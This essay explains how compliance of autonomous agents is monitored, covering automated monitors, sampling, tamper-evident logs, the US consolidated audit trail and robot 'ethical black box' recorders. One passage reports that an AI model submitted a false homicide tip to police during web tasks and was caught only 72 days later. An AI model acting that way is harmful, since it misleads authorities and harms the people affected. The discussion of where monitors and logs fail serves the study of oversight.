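# Monitoring compliance across millions of autonomous agents: self-auditing robots and tamper-evident decision logs

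## Why compliance is hard to check when machines decide in milliseconds

Compliance monitoring checks whether people, companies or machines followed the rules that apply to them. For most of its history it has concerned people. Tax inspectors read accounts, factory inspectors walk the floor, and police officers watch the road. A growing part of it now concerns agents, meaning robots and software systems that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, trading programs, and AI systems that write code or send email. The company or person that runs an agent, called its operator, usually holds the records of what the agent did.

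The rules for autonomous agents come from traffic law, market regulation, contracts with customers or an operator's own policy on what its software may access or change. Nobody can supervise these agents as they would a handful of clerks, because the software acts several times a second in thousands of copies. Engineers and regulators often propose one of two remedies. A self-report is a machine's own statement of whether it kept to its rules. A tamper-evident decision log is a time-ordered record of what an agent sensed, decided and did, built so that a checker can detect later changes.

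### Recording, judging and acting

Monitoring involves three tasks, each of which can fail independently. Someone has to record what the agent did, judge the record against a rule, and act on the judgement by stopping the agent, repairing it or penalising its operator.

An incident from 2026 shows that recording an agent's actions does not ensure that anyone reviews them promptly. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. The transcript recorded the submission, but Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September, 72 days later, according to the police department's account in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions also barred steps such as logging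 in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms, so a reviewer who read the transcript on the first day, with only those instructions to go by, might have found nothing to object to.

Judging compliance therefore requires a rule precise enough to apply. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) requires the claim being tested to specify, before anyone opens a record, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and how the evidence will be judged. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to test, but a claim that every email with an attachment sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a given policy can go forward. Even then, rules that depend on meaning remain difficult to check. Zhao gives the example of a ban on disclosing identifying information, where a log's data fields are not enough to determine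 compliance.

An autonomous agent can act faster than a person can review its actions. In July 2026, one intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, according to the software author Brian Kuan in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. A person reading one action a minute, without sleep, would need about twelve days to read them all.

### One day with a million agents

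Figures published by Anthropic show that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or some 21,000 in all. A second system examines transcripts afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that each week this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases go to people. Anthropic measures this supervision by coverage, latency and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). All three describe the monitoring effort and don't count the violations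 that every monitor missed.

If the billion decisions all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about once every 80 seconds. Many machines decide far faster. For illustration, a million agents that each make ten decisions a second would make 864 billion decisions a day. If one decision in a million breaks a rule, that is 864,000 violations a day. An automatic checker that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other decisions would find about 855,000 of them and miss about 8,600. It would also raise about 864 million false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand would be real. Reviewing each day's alarms at one minute per alarm would take 1.8 million people working eight-hour shifts.

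The cause is the rarity of violations. Let v be the share of decisions that break the rule, s the share of violations the checker catches and f the share of innocent decisions it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

sv / (sv + f(1 − v)).

When v is tiny, the ratio of v to f settles almost everything. Raising s from 99% to 100% leaves the answer at about one in a thousand. Lowering f changes it a great deal, as these figures for the same illustrative day show:

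| Innocent decisions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.64 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 864 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 8.64 million | about 1 in 11 |
| 0.0001% | 864,000 | about 1 in 2 |

The 0.1% in the example may be too optimistic for the checkers now in use, at least for rules that depend on meaning. Anthropic runs a system that screens conversations with its models for harmful activity. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on one model the system identifies 94% of high-priority cases, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 94% was measured against a more expensive classifier, which can itself be wrong, and conversations differ from robot movements or trades. A speed limit is much easier to check, because the checker compares two numbers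 and is wrong mainly when the sensor is.

Operators can run checkers in sequence, with each one reviewing only the alarms raised by the one before. In the illustration, a second checker with the same error rates would leave about 864,000 false alarms and 847,000 real ones a day, and a third would leave fewer than 900 false ones. This works only if the checkers err independently, and two models trained on similar data may well make mistakes on the same cases. Each stage also discards some true violations, for a total of about 26,000 a day after three stages.

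Anthropic's screening before execution usually takes seconds, according to Mint. That is fast enough for an agent that decides every 80 seconds, but too slow for a machine that decides ten times a second. The faster machine needs a very simple built-in check, such as a hard cap on speed or order size, and any subtler check has to be done afterwards, from a record of its decisions.

### What a random sample can establish

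Inspectors rarely check every decision, and often they don't need to. If a fraction v of decisions break the rule and an inspector checks n decisions at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − v)^n. If one decision in a million breaks the rule, a thousand checks have a 0.1% chance of finding a violation, and a million checks have a 63% chance.

The same formula shows how many checks in a row must come back clean before the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If the rate were one in a million, a clean run that long would occur at most one time in twenty. So (1 − v)^n must be no more than 0.05, which makes n about 3/v, or three million checks. That number hardly depends on how many decisions the agents made. It amounts to one in every 288,000 decisions on the illustrative day, and the automatic checker from the example would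 raise only about 3,000 false alarms on a sample that size, which people could clear in 50 hours.

Sampling avoids the flood of false alarms, but it only estimates the violation rate and misses nearly every individual violation. If one decision in a million is a violation, a sample of three million decisions would include about three of the day's 864,000 violations. A rate just under the threshold would still allow almost that many. A low average across the fleet also doesn't help someone who was hurt by a particular robot and wants to know about that robot.

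The method also assumes that the draw is random and that violations are spread evenly among the agents. Suppose instead that one agent in the million breaks the rule every time and the others never do. The overall rate is still one in a million, and a million random checks would miss that agent more than a third of the time. Checking each agent once would be certain to find it, provided the inspector can tell the agents apart. Every version of the calculation also assumes that the decisions are available to sample, but a sample from a log can include only the decisions that somebody recorded.

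### Whom a penalty reaches

Checking also matters because it can deter violations. To deter a violation, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain from it. If inspectors sample three million of the day's 864 billion decisions, each decision has a 1 in 288,000 chance of being reviewed. A violation worth one cent then needs a penalty above $2,880, and one worth ten dollars needs nearly $3 million, which looks far out of proportion to the offence.

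Repeated violations are easier for an inspector to catch. An operator whose agents commit the same one-cent violation a million times in a day gains $10,000 and faces a 97% chance that the sample includes at least one instance. A fine of about $10,400 for the practice as a whole would be enough to remove the expected profit. Sampling therefore deters systematic cheating fairly well, but it is poor at deterring rare, lucrative breaches.

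A fine doesn't change a machine's behavior unless its designers build in some equivalent, such as a training penalty that makes violations less likely. Ordinary deterrence works on the operator, which weighs the expected penalty against the expense of better design and closer supervision. But the operator also influences the chance of detection, because it usually keeps the records. If the law punishes recorded violations and ignores missing records, the operator benefits from keeping poor records. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as a finding separate from any verdict on the agent, and leaves open whether missing records should ever count as a violation. Without some penalty for missing records, I would expect deterrence to fail for the operators with the most to hide.

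### Two early proposals

In 2016, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed that AI systems should oversee other AI systems. Their essay, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, gives three reasons why people cannot do this alone. Learning systems keep changing after launch and may drift from their programmers' guidelines. They are opaque, sometimes because of corporate secrecy and sometimes because they are too large for even their builders to understand. They also make many choices without human input.

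The Etzionis called the overseers "AI Guardians" and gave them different jobs. An interrogator would work out why a fleet of drones keeps crashing. An auditor would examine a hospital system's treatment decisions, and a monitor would run in a self-driving car to keep it from learning to speed from other drivers. An enforcer might warn a military contractor about repeated hacking and, if the contractor ignored the warnings, alert its clients or suspend its clearance. The essay also describes "ethics bots", which would infer an owner's moral preferences from past behaviour and use them to steer the owner's machines, which is closer to guidance than to compliance.

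They argued that a guardian need not be smarter than the system it watches, and compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects. The comparison holds for rules with a measurable threshold. A breaker responds to one quantity, electric current, which has a known danger level. Nothing comparable exists for judging whether an advertising system discriminates between men and women, another of their examples. When they addressed who guards the guardians, they said that people should have the final say and that every system should have an off switch. This rightly gives people authority, but someone still has to notice when a system should be switched off.

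The layered structure is now used in practice. Issues in Science and Technology's *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (2023) quotes the Etzionis' description of it as "a tiered decision-making system". Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which automated monitors come first and about 50 cases a week go to people.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write that overseers lack information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they assess three ways to supply it.

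An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's outputs, such as a header on its requests to an online service. It can show only that an agent was involved, or it can identify a particular agent and link to a card listing its user, developer and deployer. If people report an agent running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier in the transactions to the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

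Real-time monitoring checks behaviour as it happens and may intervene. Chan and colleagues expected it to be automated because of the speed and volume involved. Since the monitor must decide at once, they thought it best suited to clear rules, such as limits on tools and permissions, bans on leaking sensitive data or caps on usage. It can also combine signals from several agents, for instance when prices set by separate agents move together, suggesting collusion. Real-time monitoring can work without keeping records. A messaging service can delete a harmful message without storing the chat, and some cloud providers already offered business customers abuse monitoring without logging. This gives customers more privacy, but leaves outsiders no record they could use to check whether the filter worked correctly.

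Activity logs fill that gap by recording certain inputs and outputs, so that investigators can trace a harm to its source. The deployer and the provider of a tool that the agent uses can each keep a log of their own side of the transaction. Chan and colleagues argued that some logs must be kept longer than the agents they describe, because some harms appear late. For example, a company's hiring agent may entrench a bias that becomes visible only across many decisions.

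They acknowledged drawbacks and did not recommend immediate adoption. They wanted access to agent records limited to the minimum that a legitimate purpose requires, because if agents act for people in most of daily life, those records also show what the people do. Users who run downloadable agents on their own hardware bypass the deployer. Tool providers could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent may get around this by using a website the way a person would. They added that visibility "is not by itself sufficient", since the people an agent harms may have no power to intervene.

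A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) still described visibility into agents as limited. By 2026, two of the three measures had entered practical guidance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists logs of the full chain of execution and persistent agent identities as foundational controls. It calls for identities specific enough to distinguish identical copies of an agent, which an inspector would need in order to check every agent once. Such guidance shows what specialists now expect of operators, but gives little evidence of how many comply.

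### What a seal protects

A log is useful to outsiders only if they can trust it, and cryptography provides part of that trust. The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change. If a mail server stores an attachment's hash at delivery and someone later alters one figure in the file, the altered file's hash will not match the stored one. Log designers use hashes to link entries in chains or in branching structures called Merkle trees.

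A digital signature identifies the source of data. The signer computes it from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. When a company's authorisation server signs a permission to send an email, the mail gateway can confirm that the permission came from that server and that nobody has changed it since. Signed data can still be false, such as the wrong speed recorded by a robot with a faulty speedometer.

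A tamper-evident record lets a checker detect later changes, much as a broken foil seal shows that someone has opened a medicine bottle. A tamper-proof record could not be changed at all. Zhao lists being tamper-proof among the claims that evidence cannot establish. An auditor can find that a log matches its fingerprints, but a match does not show that nobody could have altered the log.

Detecting tampering also depends on who holds the log's fingerprints. Help Net Security points out that an operator with sole control of a hash-linked log can delete a day's entries and recompute every later fingerprint, leaving the file consistent. The operator could hide an edited entry the same way. These changes can be detected only if an outside party holds a fingerprint from before they were made.

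A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written, and it is complete if it records everything it should. In a teaching case that Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log passes every cryptographic test and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The tests do not prove that the log is intact or complete. No outside party holds an earlier fingerprint of the log, so the operator could have rewritten it and sealed it again. The fourth email may be an action the log missed or the work of a person sharing the account.

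Because a log can have integrity without being complete, the claim that an agent always followed its rules is easier to disprove than to support. One authenticated violation refutes it. Supporting it requires evidence that no action went unrecorded, which the agent's log alone cannot provide, even with three million clean entries. Zhao therefore asks for a second record of the same actions, kept by a party outside the agent's control.

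## The US stock market's audit trail: recording every order across many firms

Stock trading is well suited to supplying the second record that Zhao asks for, because orders pass from one firm to another and both can record them. The United States set out to collect both records after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share indices temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and of the futures regulator published their reconstruction of that afternoon almost five months later, on 30 September.

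Investigators had no single record of all orders and trades. Brokers could supply "electronic blue sheets", which list completed trades but not the orders, changes and cancellations around them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers, kept an order record for many stocks, and the options exchanges kept another. To combine these records, investigators had to translate them into one format and match entries on shared fields. If the records shared no suitable field, someone might have to link them by hand, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

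The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) argued that the system would help regulators reconstruct events better and find violations sooner, giving them a better chance of freezing the profits. The final version, Rule 613 of July 2012, required the exchanges and FINRA to build the system together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they declared the system complete on 15 July 2024.

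### One order, several reports

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 500 shares. The broker's software sends the order to an exchange, which fills 300 shares, and the broker then cancels the other 200. The broker reports that it received the order, routed it and cancelled the remainder. The exchange reports that the order arrived, that 300 shares traded and that the rest was cancelled. Both include the order's main terms, such as the stock, price, size and any special instructions. If the broker had passed the order to a second broker, the second would also have reported receiving it and routing it onward. This is two-sided reporting, in which the sender and receiver each describe the same hand-over.

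Each firm labels the order with its own identifier. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the system, links the sender's identifier to the receiver's each time one firm passes the order to another, then gives the whole chain one number. A regulator can search for that number to get the order's full history across all the firms that handled it.

The time on each report comes from the reporting firm's own clock. FINRA's Rule 6820 requires brokers to keep the clocks that stamp electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of the atomic clock at the US standards institute. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by 100 milliseconds while both comply, which is long enough for a trading program to react many times. This matters little when tracing a single order, because a broker must send an order before an exchange can receive it, even if the timestamps suggest otherwise. If two unrelated orders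 reach the same exchange, that exchange's clock shows which arrived first. But a regulator may not be able to tell which of two brokers' programs acted first, before either order reached an exchange.

The reports then go through a fixed schedule of checks and corrections:

| Deadline (Eastern Time) | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Day after the trade, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges submit their reports |
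| Day after the trade, noon | FINRA CAT finishes its first checks and returns errors |
| Second day, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| Third day, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges resubmit corrected reports |
| Sixth day, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected and linked data |

If the broker reports sending an order and the exchange has no matching receipt, the link fails. FINRA CAT returns the error, and the firms check their own records and resubmit. In December 2025 the exchanges suggested a cheaper schedule with only two rounds of error feedback. Brokers objected that they would have less time to fix errors and that the data would be less accurate, and the exchanges left the idea out of their formal proposal.

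Two-sided reporting lets regulators detect missing orders, which they couldn't do from one firm's log alone. If a broker leaves an order out of its reports, the exchange's record still shows it. This check doesn't cover what customers asked for, because customers don't report to the system and regulators have only the broker's account. Two firms can also defeat the check by agreeing to file matching false reports.

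The SEC has begun to drop some of this duplicate reporting. Some brokers set an instruction such as "do not route" once, on their connection to an exchange, and it applies to every order sent over that connection. The instruction is usually not in the order message or the broker's own records, so reporting it would have required costly changes across the industry. In November 2023 the SEC excused senders from reporting six such settings, including "do not route", on orders to exchanges. In January 2026 it extended the relief to the other settings and to orders sent to brokers and other trading venues, but receivers must still report the settings. Trading firms also want to stop reporting the orders and cancellations they send to exchanges. The SEC asked in April whether one-sided reports would be less accurate. They would cost less to store, but regulators would find it harder to notice an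 order that an exchange had omitted or misdescribed.

### What it costs to record an industry

The system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion on each of 252 trading days. That is about 70% of the 864 billion daily decisions of the imaginary million agents. The 2016 plan's forecast was 58 billion a day. Much of the growth comes from options, where trading firms continually update the prices they quote. SEC staff counted a median of 8.8 billion option quotes a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

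At this volume, an error rate of one event in a thousand would leave 611 million errors in the day's data. Current rules set error thresholds for the system as a whole and for each reporter, but in April the SEC reopened the question of what rate, if any, it should require. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC's November 2026 proposal would replace the thresholds with a requirement that firms correct past reports, keep written correction procedures, and review those procedures at least once a year. A firm could then meet the procedural requirement without meeting a numerical accuracy target.

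The cost of computing stayed roughly flat from 2022 to 2024, while the volume grew by 41%. In its order of 27 March approving a further round of savings, the SEC (2026) repeats the operating company's figures for cloud fees, from which the cost per event follows:

| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Fees per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
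| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

Storing and processing a million events costs less than a dollar, which suggests that storage alone need not prevent industry-wide logging of other machines. But these events are short, structured entries, and a robot's camera footage would take far more space. The fees also leave out what brokers and exchanges spend preparing and correcting their reports, a figure the SEC was still asking them for in April.

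The SEC estimated in 2016 that running the audit trail would cost $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, complained that costs had "ballooned beyond belief", as InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reports. Successive cuts reduced the 2025 budget to about $188 million, including $122 million for cloud hosting, and the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

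Some of these savings come from linking and keeping less data. FINRA CAT no longer has to link option market makers' quotes into order histories, and the operators may delete those quotes after six months and everything else after three years. Chan and colleagues wanted some agent logs kept for longer because certain harms appear late, which is also a concern here. Brokers must still preserve some trading records for six years, but a regulator investigating an older case has to request them from each firm separately.

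### Who pays, and who controls the record

A 2023 SEC funding order let the exchanges pass their whole share of the cost on to brokers. Brokers and their allies sued, and on 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside. The judges found that the SEC had relied on its outdated 2016 estimates and had not explained why exchanges could now shift 100% of the cost, according to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the decision left the system itself intact. The exchanges kept it running on reserves they had collected under the cancelled order. The trading firm Citadel Securities has demanded $119 million back, according to Corso's *Citadel Securities Lobbies SEC For $119M CAT Fee Refund* (2026).

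Under a new model approved in March 2026, the exchanges and FINRA together pay a third of the bill, and the buyers' brokers and the sellers' brokers pay a third each. The exchanges may not create a fee that passes their third directly to their members, and the brokers' contributions end in March 2028 unless the SEC acts. According to a FINRA filing (2026), the fee from May 2026 is $0.000001 per share traded, so the broker in the example would owe no more than three-hundredths of a cent on its customer's 300 shares. Opponents went back to the same appeals court within days.

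Brokers also objected that they had no say in what they were paying for. They sit only on an advisory panel, while each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the system. FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. The arrangement is also awkward for oversight, because the exchanges own the record that regulators would use to check them.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take direct control of the audit trail. Brokers and exchanges would send substantially the same data as before to the SEC or its contractor, and congressional appropriations would fund the system. The proposal includes most of what SIFMA had requested for the securities industry in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The industry would still pay indirectly, because the SEC recovers its appropriation through fees on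 the exchanges, which usually pass them on to brokers and their customers. According to Accounting Today's August article *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*, any such change would come no earlier than late 2027.

### Following a customer without a name

The original design would have held personal details of everyone who traded. Critics, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute in *Victory for liberty*, regard the trail as intrusive government surveillance, and a lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require it. The SEC exempted social security numbers from reporting in 2020. Its *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) did the same for names, addresses and birth years, on the grounds that thieves who obtained them could impersonate customers and get into their accounts. An order of January 2026 made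 these exemptions permanent and allowed the operators to delete the names and addresses they had already collected.

Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers because the customer has the same identifier at each. Each broker converts the customer's social security or tax number into an interim code, and a separate secure system converts that code into the identifier. The social security or tax number never enters the trail. Foreign customers may show different identity documents to different brokers and end up with several identifiers, which makes their trading harder to trace.

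Regulators must now ask the broker for a customer's name, often through the electronic blue sheets that they had expected the trail to make largely redundant. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because searching for suspicious patterns requires knowing that the same person placed two orders, but not who that person is until something suspicious turns up. The exchanges have also suggested dropping the identifiers, but the New York Stock Exchange objected that it needs them for its regulatory work.

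### What regulators can and cannot see

The trail is most useful for violations that span several firms. Front-running, for example, means trading ahead of a large order that the trader knows is coming. If the trader uses a different broker from the one handling the large order, neither broker's records alone would reveal the pattern. In December 2022 the SEC brought charges over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, and CNA reports that the SEC cited the trail's data in that case. The investor advocacy group Better Markets cited the case to defend the system in its *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). One case doesn't show how often the data are decisive, but the exchanges told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback", according to *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026).

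Records of cancellations help investigators detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders it means to cancel so that others misread demand. The blue sheets contain no cancelled orders, so they can't reveal spoofing. The audit trail can, but an honest trader who changes its mind produces the same entries as a spoofer. Investigators have to infer intent from repetition, from who profited, or from evidence outside the trail, such as emails or the trading program's code. The reports have no field for the signal a program reacted to, so the trail is more a log of actions than of decisions. Automated searches of it will raise false alarms for the reasons given earlier.

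The trail also cannot stop an order before it executes. Regulators first see the raw data two mornings after the trade, long after a crash like that of 2010 would be over. Exchanges have to intervene while the market is open, using trading halts and limits on price movements. The trail covers stocks and listed options but not futures. Investigators reconstructing the 2010 crash traced its start to a large automated sale of stock-index futures, so anyone investigating a similar event would still need another regulator's records.

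### Why robots are harder

Three features of the stock market made even this much possible. There are only a few types of event to record, since an order is received, routed, changed, cancelled or executed, and each type has defined fields. The firms that report are licensed, and the exchanges and FINRA must enforce the rules on their own members. Most of the important events also involve a second firm that has its own reasons to keep an accurate record. Despite these advantages, the work took twelve years from the adoption of Rule 613.

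When a delivery robot brakes for a child, no counterparty can file a matching report, and engineers would first have to agree on what counts as an event. Stock trading has a smaller version of this problem on trading floors where brokers still call out orders to one another. Commenters warned that every floor participant might need a full-time employee just to report what people said. The SEC thought cheaper methods were possible, but in June 2025 it exempted these spoken orders and quotes from the audit trail until 31 July 2030.

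## The ethical black box: a flight recorder for robots

When a delivery robot hits someone in the street, its own log may be the only record of what it was doing. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should keep such a record. They modeled it on the flight data recorder, the "black box" that preserves an aircraft's instrument readings for crash investigators. The robot's version would continuously record its sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators need this record to work out why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible, and that people are unlikely to trust robots without it.

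The word "ethical" describes the people who deploy the robot. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, explain the name in a footnote: "Because it would be unethical not to have one." Unlike robots that judge their own conduct, the recorder has no rules to apply. It only records, which is the first of the three tasks in monitoring, and people do the judging and acting. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield wrote that the law should require a standard recorder in all robots and some AI systems.

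### What the recorder stores

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) made the proposal more concrete with a first draft of an open standard. The draft standard covers social robots, meaning robots that interact with people, such as care robots and robot toys. The recorder can be a separate device or software running beside the robot's controller.

Data flow in one direction, from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect how the robot operates. One benefit promised in the draft is that a robot could answer a user's question about why it did something. To do that, the robot would have to read its own recorder, which would break the one-way rule, according to a footnote.

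The recorder holds three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. A single "data data" record gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the rest are "robot data" records, which describe what the robot sensed and did. The draft includes this sample from a small two-wheeled robot:

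| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 20 April 2022, 16:40:20 | When the recorder wrote the entry |
| Battery | 255 | Battery level |
| Wheels | −175.54 and 102.09 | Angles of the left and right wheels |
| Infrared sensors 1–5 and 8 | 0.05 each | Readings from six sensors |
| Infrared sensors 6 and 7 | 0.23 and 0.15 | Higher readings from the other two |
| Decision | 0020, "obstacle detected" | Turn left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
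| Wi-Fi | 1:255 | Connected, good signal |
| Checksum | CFA3569A | A short value for checking the entry |

An investigator can compare the decision with the sensor readings recorded beside it. Two sensors stand out from the other six, which fits the stated reason. But the number 0020 means "turn left" only on this robot, because the draft lets each manufacturer or operator choose its own codes. The recorder also copies the stated reason from the robot's own software without checking it.

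The decision field and the reason inside it are optional, as are the fields for motors, cameras and every other sensor. Optional sensor fields make sense because robots differ in their equipment, but every robot within the standard's scope makes decisions. The compulsory fields are little more than the record's size, the date, the time on both the recorder's and the robot's clocks, and the checksum. The sample omits the robot's clock time. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and still leave investigators with almost no information about the robot's conduct.

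The draft suggests recording motor positions and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and user commands as they arrive. A machine that decides ten times a second would make 20 decisions between routine records, and the draft doesn't require the recorder to keep any of them.

Once the store is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. The draft's example uses camera images of 307,200 bytes. One image every ten seconds adds up to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, which would fill a 32-gigabyte memory card in less than two weeks. The draft has no command to freeze the store after an accident, so an operator could erase old records just by keeping the robot running. Chan and colleagues worried about harms that take time to appear, and the evidence of these would usually be overwritten before anyone noticed the harm.

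### What the checksum can detect

Each record ends with a checksum computed from its contents. The draft specifies a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash function, "to be determined", but allows only eight hexadecimal characters for it, which hold 32 bits. Elsewhere the draft allows only four.

Any of these checksum lengths would catch most accidental damage. If a failing memory chip changes part of a record, the checksum an investigator recomputes will almost certainly differ from the stored one. A 32-bit checksum would miss random damage in about one in four billion cases.

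The checksum does not reliably reveal deliberate changes, however. The function uses no secret key, so anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum and store it with the altered text. Giving the original checksum to an outside party beforehand would not solve the problem, because an editor could keep changing some unimportant text, such as a field reserved for the manufacturer, until the altered record produced the original checksum. With 32 bits, that takes around four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes. Designers of non-cryptographic hashes aim for speed and make little effort to prevent such matches. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to make the search impractical.

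Each checksum also covers only one record, and nothing links that record to the one before. Someone could delete an entry and correct the total in the "data data" record, leaving only a gap in the timestamps, or fill the gap with an invented entry. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) defines the recorder as a system for "securely recording" data, but the draft gives little protection against the operator. Winfield acknowledged that the draft was incomplete and covered only the data and their format. Other researchers have used a blockchain to try to make robot records harder to alter.

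### Recording how a robot weighed its options

Some robots have an ethical governor, software that restricts the robot's choices using rules drawn from an ethical theory. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) proposed that the black box also record the governor's internal states. In one design from the paper, the governor has a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other software marks which principles each available action would violate, and the robot picks the least bad action according to the ranking.

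Suppose a care robot swerves to avoid a vase and hits someone's leg. A record of its sensors and motors would show the collision. The governor's record could also show where the reasoning went wrong. If swerving wasn't marked as harmful to a person, the software that assesses actions failed to predict the harm. If it was marked and the governor still chose it over breaking the vase, the fault lies in the ranking or the code that applies it. If braking was never among the options, the designers should check the software that generates them. Each fault would need a different repair, perhaps by a different company.

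This part of the proposal comes closest to a real decision log, but it works best when the rules are explicit. Charisi and colleagues note that a complex learned system may weigh a million features, and that any explanation short enough for people to follow would be partly inaccurate. They left open what the recorder should store, how often, for how long and with what privacy protection. They also expected manufacturers to treat the reasoning process as a trade secret. The 2022 draft has no fields for a governor's states, so a manufacturer would have to put them in the text of the reason or in a field it defines itself.

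### Three staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's research project tested the recorder by staging accidents and asking volunteers to investigate them. In the first scenario, an elderly woman falls at home while her care robot wanders about without calling for help. In a pilot in April 2022, five members of the Bristol laboratory played the resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager. Only the person playing the resident knew the whole plot. Two Oxford researchers then inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's log. According to Winfield, they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although some of the testimony was unreliable.

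RoboTIPS (2025), the project's news page, reports the same success in July 2022 with two specialists, one in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. Neither account identifies which log entries were decisive, and Winfield withheld the pilot's findings so that the team could reuse the scenario. The 2020 paper includes an imagined investigation of Rose's fall, in which the witnesses can't explain why the robot was wandering. The log shows that it kept losing its connection to the home's sensors, that its camera data were faulty, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. The example shows what the team hoped a log would add, but the team made up both the log and the investigators' conclusions.

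The second exercise, in June 2023, concerned a girl's attachment to a robot dog whose behaviour changed because of a software virus. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged the investigation but not the harm to the child. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators used testimony and the log to find the cause of the robot's misbehaviour.

The third exercise, in February 2024, shows more about the limits of a log. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes a staged accident involving Paul, a warehouse worker who wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. Paul gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then keeps working alone, against his manager's advice, until a box falls on his face. Student volunteers played most of the parts, and an academic played the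 manufacturer's expert. Carl Macrae, a specialist in accident investigation, led the two-person inquiry. The frame sent 12 values a second by Bluetooth to a laptop, where the recording software stored them.

The log helped most with the second accident. Paul said the frame had stopped responding, while his manager suspected that he had been upset and made a wrong movement. Every value in the log fell to zero at the moment of the accident, which supported Paul's account. The organisers had cut the power as part of the plot. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to keep a power cut from locking the frame under load.

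The investigators could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the frame's arms at the time of the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favour. But an unplanned fault that day had kept the recorder from recording data from the muscle sensors, so they could not be confident. The log was incomplete even though nobody had altered it.

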